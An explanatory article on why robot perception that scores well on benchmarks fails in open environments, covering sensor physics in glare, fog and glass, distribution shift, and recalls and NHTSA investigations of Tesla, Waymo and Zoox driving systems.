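# Robust perception for autonomous robots: why machine vision and touch that work in benchmarks fail in open environments

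## How robots sense the world and how sensing is tested

Robot perception is the step that turns raw sensor signals into estimates a robot can act on, such as where a cup stands, how far away a wall is, or whether an object is sliding out of the fingers. This step is fairly easy on a classical production line because engineers design the workplace together with the robot and leave little room for surprises, as the Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains. Self-driving cars, delivery robots, drones and household robots work in open environments, where the designers did not fix or list the objects, people, light and weather in advance. A robot there must infer its surroundings from partial and noisy measurements, as *Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) stresses.

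Many perception systems score well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule, but still fail in open environments. This is partly because of how robots turn signals into movement and partly because of what benchmark scores measure.

### From signal to movement

A mobile robot with one arm has to fetch a glass from a kitchen table. Light from a lamp reflects off the glass onto the camera's chip (the physical signal). The chip converts the light into numbers, a few for each pixel (the sensor reading). Software picks out the pixels that belong to the glass and computes where the glass stands (the estimate). A planning program chooses a grasp and a path for the arm (the decision), and the motors carry them out (the movement). Gammelli and colleagues divide this chain into see, think and act. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*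 (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides it into sense, understand, decide and act. In both versions, each step uses the output of the previous one.

The estimate is where a small fault in a reading becomes a fault in the world, and the arithmetic is short. In the simplest camera model, a point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres in front of it lands on pixel column

u = αX/Z + u₀,

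where α is the focal length in pixels and u₀ is the column at the image centre. One image supplies u and leaves both X and Z open. Given a distance reading Z for that pixel, the sideways position follows: X = (u − u₀)Z/α. Suppose α is 600, the glass appears 150 pixels to the right of the centre, and the distance reading is 0.80 m. The glass is then 0.20 m to the right. Now suppose the sensor's light passes through the glass and returns from a wall behind it, so that the reading is 1.00 m. The same formula puts the glass 0.25 m to the right and 20 cm too far back. The wrong point lies on the same line of sight as the real glass, so a hand that approaches along that line knocks the glass over on its way. The planner made no mistake; it planned a good path to the wrong place.

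The robot also needs to know where its camera is and which way it points. The manual in *OpenRUA* (2026), a project on software agents that operate robots, includes a small tool that converts a pixel into a point in room coordinates, using the depth reading, the camera's internal constants and the robot's record of its own position. If someone bends the camera's bracket by three degrees and nobody corrects the record, the computed point moves by about 4 cm at the distance of the glass.

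When a grasp fails, the outcome alone rarely shows which step went wrong. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), discusses a task in which a gripper closes on a cup without securing it. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp may have been wrong for that cup, or the motion may have come too late.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records how much light of each colour reaches each pixel. It emits no light, so its readings depend on ambient light. A single image does not determine how far away objects are.

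A depth camera adds a distance measurement to each pixel. Some models project an infrared pattern and measure its distortion, some time the returning light, and some compare the views of two infrared cameras. Gammelli and colleagues put the useful range of most consumer models at 0.5 to 5 metres, with errors that can grow from millimetres at one metre to several centimetres at the far end. They add that these cameras cannot measure transparent or highly reflective surfaces. This is a problem for robots that have to pick up objects such as drinking glasses.

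Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. If c is the speed of light and t the time for the round trip, the distance is d = ct/2. A wall 10 metres away returns the pulse after about 67 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance to whatever reflects them. It can also use the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes, to measure how fast an object approaches or recedes. *Real Deep Research for AI, Robotics and Beyond* (2025) lists range and Doppler together as the output of robot radars.

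A touch sensor measures where something presses on a patch of the robot's surface and, in many designs, how hard. *Physical AI* (2026), a different survey from Gao's with the same main title, distinguishes touch sensors from force sensors, which measure only the total load passing through a part such as the wrist. Some touch sensors are soft fingertips with a camera inside that films the skin as it deforms, and others are grids of small sensing elements.

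Sight and touch sensors differ greatly in coverage and speed. In *Active Cross-Modal Visuo-Tactile Perception of Deformable Linear Objects* (2026), a robot arm locates cables with a depth camera and a touch sensor. The camera measures 848 × 480 distances 30 times a second, or about 12 million distances a second. The touch sensor has only 12 elements but reads them 1,000 times a second. A kitchen robot needs both senses because an image can show the shape of a glass but leave its weight and slipperiness uncertain.

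A sensor's accuracy in the laboratory is also a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a flux-gate compass, which responds to the iron and steel in a building as readily as to magnetic north and is often useless indoors. Engineers can correct a systematic error, one that repeats predictably, through calibration, which means measuring how the reading relates to the true quantity and adjusting for the difference. But measurement conditions keep changing as a robot moves, so errors that looked systematic in the laboratory start to look random.

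### Separate perception stages and end-to-end policies

The glass robot described so far has a separate perception stage that outputs an explicit estimate of the glass's position, which engineers can check with a tape measure. Many newer robots produce no such estimate. They run a policy, a program (usually a trained network) that maps observations directly to actions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language network. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "fetch the glass" and outputs arm movements.

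A robot that goes straight from images to actions still has to locate the glass. Gammelli and colleagues argue that end-to-end systems still have to perceive, reason and act, but with blurred boundaries between these functions. Testing differs greatly, however, because a separate perception stage has its own error rate, whereas the plainest measure of an end-to-end policy is its success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. Testers cannot tell from a low success rate alone whether the policy misjudged the position of the glass or located it correctly and gripped it badly. Hybrid systems are common, and some let testers inspect part of what the network has computed.

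### Benchmarks and trials on real robots

To build a perception benchmark, a team drives or carries sensors through several places and records their output. People, often with software help, then label the recordings, for example by drawing a box around each car or an outline around each glass. The team splits the labeled recordings into two parts. Developers train models on one part, and a scoring program compares the models' outputs with the labels on the other, which the developers may not see. The score is usually an average over all test cases.

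The training and test parts of a dataset typically come from the same sensors, places and months. This practice rests on what Hodge and colleagues describe as the "closed-world assumption", that training data, test data and the data a system meets in operation all come from one distribution. Splitting one collection makes the training and test data match each other, but it doesn't make either match the place where the robot will work.

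The average also carries decisions by the people who built the test. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The RoboSense Challenge*, report on a 2025 robot-perception competition with 143 registered teams. One contest put questions about driving scenes to vision-language models and weighted each type of question by how many of them the test contained. In the second phase the organisers' baseline model scored 81.7% on questions about image corruption and 19.3% on open questions about the scene; its average was 43.7%, a figure that describes neither ability. In another contest, simulated robots moved through buildings with people in them, and the total score combined arrival at the goal, path length and distance kept from people. It had no separate term for collisions, and the winning entry hit a simulated person in 32.4% of its runs. (Its successes and collisions together come to 98.4%, so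 a collision probably ended the run and cost points that way.)

In a trial on a real robot, each movement helps determine the next image, whereas recorded test images stay the same whatever the model outputs. A trial also includes the motors, the delays and the friction of the actual glass. But as Gao and colleagues point out, real attempts take time, equipment and often human effort to supervise and reset the scene. A trial may consist of only a few dozen attempts in one room, while a benchmark can hold many thousands of images. Images in a simulation also respond to the robot's movements, but how realistic the simulation is depends on whoever programmed it.

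### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it operates. *DataMIL* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for robots, warns that even slight changes in lighting, camera position or robot dynamics can greatly alter the data.

An invented example shows what this does to an average. Suppose a detector makes errors on 1% of images in clear air and on 40% of images in fog. If a fraction f of the images contains fog, its average error is

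(1 − f) × 1% + f × 40%.

If a detector has an error rate of 1% without fog and 40% in fog, its overall error rate on a test set with 1% fog is 0.99% + 0.40% = 1.39%. At a harbour where fog covers 20% of operating time, the overall rate is 0.8% + 8% = 8.8%, more than six times as high, even though the detector's error rate in each kind of weather is unchanged. Hodge and colleagues call this type of change covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same.

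Ranking teams by average error can also put the wrong one first, for example when one team halves the detector's error in clear air and another halves its error in fog.

| Detector | Clear air | Fog | Test set (1% fog) | Harbour (20% fog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 40% | 1.39% | 8.8% |
| Improved in clear air | 0.5% | 40% | 0.895% | 8.4% |
| Improved in fog | 1% | 20% | 1.19% | 4.8% |

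The detector specialised for clear air ranks first on a leaderboard based on the test set, but in the harbour it would make nearly twice as many errors as the second-ranked detector.

Re-weighting of this kind works only if someone has measured the error in each condition and the condition stays the same. If the harbour's fog is thicker than any in the test set, the 40% no longer applies and nobody knows the right figure. Such fog is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data, and engineers cannot assume that a learned model's output is reliable on it. The model may still be right, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) explains that nothing guarantees this, because the model learned from a finite sample and had no access to the conditions of use.

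Shifts also differ in what changes and when. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in how a robot senses a scene from changes in how the scene responds to its actions. If the camera is knocked, the same glass in the same place produces a different image. A wet glass may look almost the same as a dry one but slip from a grip that would have held the dry one. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, tests both conditions that are altered from the start and conditions that change partway through a task. A policy might cope with a dark kitchen but fail when someone switches off the light while the robot is reaching.

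### Why errors matter more in a robot

A robot's perception error can change what it sees next and make another error more likely. If a kitchen robot misjudges where a glass is, it reaches to the wrong spot. Its arm may then block the camera's view, or the glass may be rolling towards the edge of the table, a scene that perhaps never occurred in training. When an image classifier labels a glass as a vase, the mistake has no effect on the next photograph.

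Robots also have little time to act on what they sense. Gammelli and colleagues describe a drone that detects objects about 30 times a second, plans 10 times a second and updates its three-dimensional map about twice a second. At 5 metres per second, the drone flies about 2.5 metres between map updates, so an estimate that was correct when computed can be wrong by the time the drone acts on it. Contact can also cause damage that later sensing cannot undo, such as a broken glass or an injured hand, and the robot often cannot resume its original plan.

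If a task needs 20 correct estimates in a row and each has an independent 1% chance of error, at least one error occurs in about 18% of attempts. But a robot, unlike a classifier, can use feedback to correct an early mistake before it matters, for example by looking again from another angle or by nudging an object and watching how it moves. The task can therefore fail more or less often than the error rate per image.

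### The operational design domain

One response is to restrict a system to an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds or workplaces in which it is approved to run. The term comes from driving. The SAE J3016 standard, as cited in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), defines it as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed an automated driving function. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The regulations require evidence from simulation, test tracks and real-world trials. The draft required manufacturers to describe the domain by its geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*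 (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley.

A model's training data may not cover everything in its approved domain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, Chinese signs are outside the domain, but rare European signs are inside it. The detector may never have learned those rare signs because the training images contained so few, so the car can encounter signs its detector cannot handle even while operating where it is approved to.

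The limits can also exclude tasks the robot is meant to do. A household robot whose domain rules out transparent objects avoids the depth camera's worst failures but cannot fetch a glass. Even acceptable limits have to be enforced. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for developers of autonomous vehicles, calls for evidence that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control to a human driver. Detecting that change is itself a perception task, and in fog it may depend on the same camera that has just failed to detect the car ahead.

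## What has failed on public roads

The fullest public record of perception failures outside the laboratory comes from cars. In the United States, companies must report safety defects, and many crashes that involve automated driving, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). When NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis. The investigation may end in a recall. A company that recalls its robotaxis (driverless taxis that it owns and runs itself) files a report and either installs new software or narrows the conditions in which the cars may drive, usually without taking them to a workshop. If incidents continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy was adequate.

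When an autonomous car mishandles a hazard, its sensors may have missed it, for example because glare washed out the camera image. The sensors may instead have recorded the hazard without the software recognising it, or the software may have recognised it and still chosen an unsafe action. These failures need different fixes. A second kind of sensor can help against glare, but not when a car recognises a flood and drives into it. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the sensors missed a hazard or the software failed to recognise it, because they would need the raw sensor recordings, which the companies hold.

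### Glare, dust and smoke

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes the car while a human driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a system called degradation detection, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view has become poor and warn the driver. This is a run-time monitor, a program that checks during operation whether perception is still reliable.

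NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 18, 2026, when it upgraded the case to engineering analysis EA26002, it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and the investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million cars. Glare and dust physically degrade what cameras can see. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA alleges that FSD failed to detect this loss or to warn the driver properly. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD missed common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. At 65 miles per hour a car covers 29 metres every second, so a driver who gets one second's warning has probably not begun to brake when the car hits.

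Tesla's replies to the investigators revealed more crashes in similar conditions in which the alert was again missing or late. In each crash, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The main perception software and the monitor, which may share the same cameras, therefore failed in the same crashes.

A vehicle that FSD tracked and then lost had been visible to the cameras for a while. When FSD never detected the vehicle, the failure is harder to classify, because glare may have wiped the vehicle from the image or left a faint trace that the software missed. Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If that works on cameras already in the cars, the camera chips were already recording usable light and the processing discarded it, so some of these crashes would be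 failures of recognition. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the feature or on which cars.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024 and began work on an update to the monitor the day after reporting it. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, and it claimed no effect on the other six.

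On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests for information its investigators still lacked. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks how many fog, glare and dust examples Tesla used to train and test two versions of the monitor, and how often each version raised a correct alarm, raised a false one or missed a real problem. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more misses, as usually happens when a monitor raises fewer alarms.

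NHTSA also asked Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" driver alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and requested any safety studies. It asked whether public statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" are accurate. It also requested everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. An engineering analysis is an investigation, and opening one does not establish a defect.

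Smoke caused a similar failure in a car with no driver to warn. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reports in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (NHTSA, 2026) that one of its empty cars came to heavy smoke on June 20, 2026. The smoke hid an active fire scene that nobody had yet marked off with cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided it as it reversed, and the emergency crews then put cones across two of the three lanes.

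The smoke obscured the fire scene, but the car could have stayed out if it had treated the smoke itself as a reason to stop. Zoox defines the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The hard braking suggests that the software detected some danger, but too late to keep the car out.

### Closed roads that the software did not recognise

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported that its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in spring 2026 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, NHTSA, 2026). In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs, and it mentions no glare or rain that might have hidden them. These are the clearest cases in the files of the software missing hazards in plain view.

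On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The two errors look the same from outside the car. But a car that swerves into a coned lane to avoid a slow truck may have identified every cone correctly, and a better cone detector would not help if the planner gives avoiding the truck priority over staying out of the lane.

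All 13 entries happened on three days. Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so if one car fails to recognize a closure, the next one to arrive can fail too. This makes the 13 entries much weaker evidence of how many kinds of closure cause trouble than 13 unrelated errors would be, but stronger evidence of a danger specific to fleets, that one gap in recognition can send several cars into the same work zone on the same day.

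### Hazards recognised and handled badly

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached impassable floodwater on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going.

The perception system had supplied a usable but incomplete warning. Detecting water is easier than measuring its depth, and the word "potentially" in Waymo's description suggests that the software had not determined whether the car could get through. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a large puddle, but only slowing down was a mistake when the water might be a flood, where being wrong means losing control of the car.

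Waymo's cars also failed around school buses after first responding correctly. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), Waymo says that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a bus set off again before the bus switched off its lights or pulled in the arm. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that one car in Austin stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The stop shows that the software had detected a reason to wait, but not why the car drove on. The software may have stopped detecting the signals, or it may have detected them and applied the wrong rule about when to go.

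Memory is more directly at issue in Waymo's November 2026 recall over police hand signals. The recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). A human driver told to wait keeps waiting when a van passes in front of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped, which would mean the car read the signal correctly but did not remember it.

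### Whether the fixes held

The remedies combine new software with narrower operating limits. The software changes what the car perceives or does, while the limits keep the car away from the hazard without changing its perception.

| Recall | New software | Narrower operating limits |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses (December 2025) | Complete by November 17, 2025 | None reported |
| Waymo, floods (May 2026) | Final remedy still in development in May | Weather restrictions and map changes from April 20 |
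| Waymo, construction zones (June 2026) | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speed; installed June 16–29 | Freeway driving restricted after the May entries, resumed from June 25 |
| Zoox, smoke (July 2026) | Better detection of and response to smoke; released July 15 | Stronger measures to avoid active fires |
| Waymo, closed lanes (November 2026) | Still in development | No freeway driving |
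| Waymo, hand signals (November 2026) | Complete by November 6 | None reported |

An operating limit takes effect at once. Waymo imposed the flood restrictions on the day of the incident. But such a limit works only if someone can predict where the hazard will be, which is easier when flooding comes from a forecast storm than from a burst water main.

The fix in the school-bus recall has been tested the longest. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 cars. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes the filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its earlier evaluation happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on January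 12 and 14, 2026, about two months after the update.

So the violations continued after the update. The fact that most of the recorded incidents came after it is weaker evidence on whether violations became rarer. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation only in October 2025, so most of the systematic monitoring also came after the update. Even if the update had halved the rate, most of the recorded incidents could still have come later. Bot Mutiny also reports that the public filing conceals the total and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That would fit a later improvement, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it and issues a ticket.

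Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office, mentions 19 documented school bus incidents and the Austin school district's request that Waymo stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. The district said that Waymo refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

Waymo's freeway fixes have worked less well. After the Phoenix entries in April, the company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, some of them meant to improve how its cars responded to closures. In May, seven cars drove into the Bay Area work zone. Waymo then installed the June recall software, improved its handling of planned closures and enabled remote staff to help more. Eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9,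 according to Rivers.

The last three matter because Waymo had updated its software on November 6 to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The dates are not entirely certain, though. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) cites a state spokesperson who dated a three-car entry on Route 101 to November 5. If that is the same event, it happened before the update and is not evidence that the update failed. The eight incidents in October and early November count against the June remedy whichever date is right. A smaller reservation is that some of the cars in those eight incidents may not have been covered by the June recall, which applied only to Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall also covers the sixth.

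California barred Waymo from its freeways starting November 11, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these trips in five of its 13 operating areas. The suspension was Waymo's interim way of dealing with closed freeway lanes, after several rounds of software and operational changes.

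In June, Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, saw a pattern of failed quick fixes at Waymo. His article *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* lists three, for floods, school buses and construction zones, each followed by more incidents. He argues that Waymo should have begun a rapid investigation and stand-down after the first Phoenix entry on April 11. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the later Phoenix entries, but lifted the restriction before it had a fix that worked. The November recall repeats this sequence on a larger scale.

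No comparable test exists for Zoox. Its recall covers 105 cars, and a fleet that small will rarely encounter a fire that crews have not yet coned off. Several months without an incident after July 15 would therefore be weak evidence that the new software works.

### What the files cannot show

These counts are not adjusted for miles driven, so a company may have more recalls simply because its cars drive more. In its October 2025 notice on school buses, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week and inferred from that mileage that earlier, unreported incidents were likely. A fault that occurs once in ten million miles would appear about every five weeks at that mileage, but about every two years in a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week. The recalls also do not contradict Waymo's claim, quoted by Rivers, that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, because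 most of these failures caused no collision and so are not counted in crash rates.

Miles are also the wrong unit for some faults. The failure rate at school buses is the number of illegal passes divided by the number of stopped buses that the cars met, and the public files do not give the number of stopped buses. Waymo's cars made 13 freeway entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and eight in the 37 days from October 1 to November 6. These counts are hard to compare because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, the fleet grew between the two recalls, and seven of the spring entries happened on one day. Without the number of closures that the cars passed correctly, nobody can say whether the June software helped. NHTSA has asked Tesla for this kind of background figure, in its case monthly mileage for each driving mode.

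Some failures are never reported. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Near misses are even more likely to go unreported. If an FSD car loses track of the vehicle ahead in dust for two seconds and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to report.

The explanations come largely from the companies. The "description of the cause" field is blank in the 2026 recall reports on smoke, floods and construction zones, so classifying the hazards as unsensed, unrecognised or mishandled relies on a few sentences in which the manufacturers describe the defect or the event. Tesla supplied the estimate of three crashes in nine, and Zoox searched for about two weeks before concluding that its smoke incident was the only one of its kind. If that search relied on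 labels from the software that had failed to detect smoke, Zoox could have missed other cases for the same reason.

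## How weather, light and materials corrupt sensor signals

Public crash files rarely show whether a signal from the hazard reached the car's sensors, but physics limits what the sensors could have recorded. Glare, fog and glass each remove part of the signal, and software cannot recover a detail that left no trace in the reading. Some failures leave an obvious gap, such as a patch of pixels with no distance measurement, but others produce a plausible wrong number, which is more dangerous because nothing marks it as wrong.

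### Cameras in glare, darkness and dirt

During each exposure, a camera pixel measures the light that reaches it, up to a maximum. If the maximum is 10,000 photons (particles of light), the pixel gives the same reading for 10,000 photons as for ten million, so a white van in front of a low sun can disappear into a uniformly white patch. A shorter exposure keeps the sky below the maximum but darkens everything else. If the exposure is a hundredth as long, a shaded bumper that supplied 1,000 photons to a pixel supplies only ten.

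Cameras measure dim light poorly because photons arrive at random. A pixel that receives N photons on average is typically off by √N, which is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons, 10% at 100 and about 32% at ten. A better chip cannot remove this noise, because it comes from the light itself.

In October 2026 Elon Musk explained why Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop running at 11 pm. His example of what the cars struggle to see was "grey kittens on grey tarmac" (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). Suppose the tarmac sends 100 photons to each pixel and the kitten sends 110. In a single pixel, that difference is no larger than the noise. Close up, the kitten covers 100 pixels, and averaging them cuts the noise to one photon, so the kitten stands out. Far away, it covers perhaps four pixels and the averaged noise is five photons, so differences of 10 photons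 appear by chance all over the image. The kitten may therefore become detectable too late for the car to stop.

Longer exposures collect more light but smear anything that moves. If a robot turns its camera at 60 degrees per second during a 20-millisecond exposure, the view shifts by 1.2 degrees. With a focal length of 600 pixels that is a smear about 13 pixels long, enough to erase the rim of a glass. (Event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames, avoid much of this.)

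Water, snow and mud on the lens are too close to be in focus, so one drop can blur a large part of the image. *DinoRADE* (2026), a paper on combining radar with cameras, estimates that weather blocks at least part of the camera's view in about half of the 35,000 frames in K-Radar, a driving dataset that includes fog, rain, sleet and snow. The blockage is partial in an estimated 7,500 frames, heavy in 4,800 and complete in 4,900, or one frame in seven. K-Radar deliberately covers bad weather, so an average car loses its view far less often.

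### Lidar in fog, rain and smoke

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, on the way out and on the way back. For a surface wider than the beam, the light that returns from a distance R is proportional to

exp(−2αR)/R²,

where α is the fraction of light that the fog removes per metre (for small fractions). The R² is there in clear air too, because reflected light spreads out. Take α = 0.06 per metre, a fog in which a person can see about 50 metres. About 30% of the clear-air signal returns from 10 metres, 9% from 20 metres and 0.8% from 40 metres.

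A stronger laser extends a lidar's range only slightly in this fog. If the lidar can just detect a wall at 40 metres, doubling the laser's power extends the range to about 44 metres. In clear air, the same doubling would extend a 40-metre range to 57 metres.

Fog also sends light back to the sensor, most strongly from the nearest droplets. A typical lidar keeps only the two or three strongest peaks in the light returning from each direction, so peaks from fog can displace the peak from a real object. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often the real object's peak is kept. They placed one to three cars 10 to 20 metres from a lidar in a car park, blew artificial fog in between, and recorded the full returning signal in one-nanosecond steps. They used recordings of the same scene without fog to determine where the true peak should be.

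In medium fog, the cars' surfaces still returned 40 to 70% of their clear-air signal, but they produced the strongest peak on only 26.4% of the rays aimed at them. In the densest fog, where less than 40% came back, they produced the strongest peak on 11.6% of rays and one of the top three peaks on only 34.9%. So the lidar often misses an object whose light still reaches it, because a patch of fog returns a stronger signal. Software that works on the full signal could in principle recover some of those cars, but Ikeda and colleagues have not yet reported how well any method does this. Natural fog, which spreads through a whole scene, may also behave differently from a cloud blown in front of a parked car.

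Raindrops are larger and fewer than fog droplets, so they tend to cause scattered false points. A wet road can reflect the pulse forward, away from the sensor, and leave a hole in the map where there is solid ground. Thick smoke absorbs and reflects the pulse, and its near edge can look like a solid surface.

### Radar, and the trouble with weather scores

Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so fog hardly affects it. The long wavelength also makes its image coarse. A radar can distinguish two objects at the same distance if the angle between them is at least roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a 10-centimetre antenna, this angle is 0.04 radians, or about 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres, so a pedestrian next to a parked van can merge with the van in the radar image.

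Metal barriers and walls reflect radar much as a mirror reflects light. When a car's echo bounces off a barrier, it takes a longer route, so the radar reports a second car beyond the barrier where there is none. *RAF* (2026), a paper on combining cameras, lidar and radar, notes that such ghosts can also occur in good weather.

Results on the K-Radar dataset mostly match what we would expect from the physics. *RADE-Net* (2026), which presents a radar-only detector, reports that systems with lidar score highest in normal weather but drop drastically in fog, rain, sleet and snow. The radar-only detector beats them in almost every bad-weather category. It does poorly on pedestrians and bicycles, which reflect little radar, can be hidden by the smeared echoes of larger objects, and are rare in the dataset.

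In its results, all the radar and camera-radar systems scored notably better in bad weather than in normal weather. Fog does not improve radar, so the foggy recordings were presumably easier in some other way, for example because they contained fewer or closer cars.

Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found the same oddity in lidar. On two winter driving datasets, detection improved as the snowfall got heavier. Falling snow did add noise, but the cars in the heavy-snow recordings also returned many more lidar points, which outweighed the noise. Yang and Bos suspect that snow lying on the cars enlarged them and replaced shiny paint with a matt surface that scatters light back in all directions. A good benchmark score for "heavy snow" is therefore weak evidence that a detector copes with snowfall, because the score also reflects whatever else changed with the snow.

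### Depth cameras on blank walls, mirrors and glass

A stereo depth camera finds the same point in two images and measures how far it has shifted between them. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the two lenses and z the distance to the point, the shift is fB/z pixels. A small matching error σ therefore becomes a depth error of about

z²σ/(fB).

For a stereo camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, lenses 5 cm apart and a matching error of 0.25 pixel, the depth error is about 8 mm at 1 metre and 13 cm at 4 metres. At 4 metres, a point shifts by only 7.5 pixels between the two images, so the matching error is about 3% of the shift. Moving the lenses farther apart reduces the depth error but makes the camera bulkier and leaves more nearby points visible to only one lens.

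The formula assumes that the camera has matched the right point. On a blank white wall every patch looks like its neighbours, so there may be no reliable match. On a tiled wall the camera can match the wrong tile. In this example the shift at 1 metre is 30 pixels. If the pattern repeats every 5 pixels, a match that is off by one repeat can put the wall at 1.2 metres.

Some cameras project an infrared pattern to give blank walls a texture, but other light and some materials can make the pattern unreadable. *Why robots still struggle to see the real world* (Chen, 2026) lists the weaknesses of each camera design. Ambient light and other cameras' patterns interfere with cameras that measure the distortion of a projected pattern. Cameras that time returning light can register a pulse that has bounced off several surfaces as coming from a more distant object. Chen is an executive at Orbbec, which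 sells all these types, and this makes his admission that none is best everywhere more credible.

Shiny metal reflects a depth camera's infrared light away from the camera, leaving no reading, or straight into it, saturating the reading. A mirror is worse, because the camera measures the reflected room as if it lay behind the mirror. Glass gives no reading where the light bounces off and the distance to the background where the light passes through.

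*MIR-Depth* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports depth errors in TransCG, a set of real recordings of transparent objects. In its 23,524 test images, 19% of the pixels on the objects have no depth reading, which a robot can detect. The readings for the other 81% are wrong by 32 mm on average, and these errors are harder to notice.

### Repairing depth on glass

Software can fill in missing depth, but methods built for ordinary scenes treat every existing reading as correct and spread it into the gaps. On glass, they spread the background's depth across the object. One such method tested by Fu and colleagues changed no existing reading by more than a millimetre, so the 32 mm error remained. Using the colour image as a guide can also cause errors. *TransGraspNet* (2026), a paper on handling laboratory glassware, explains that many methods rely on edges in the colour image matching edges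 in depth. A pattern seen through a beaker adds edges to the colour image that don't match the beaker's shape.

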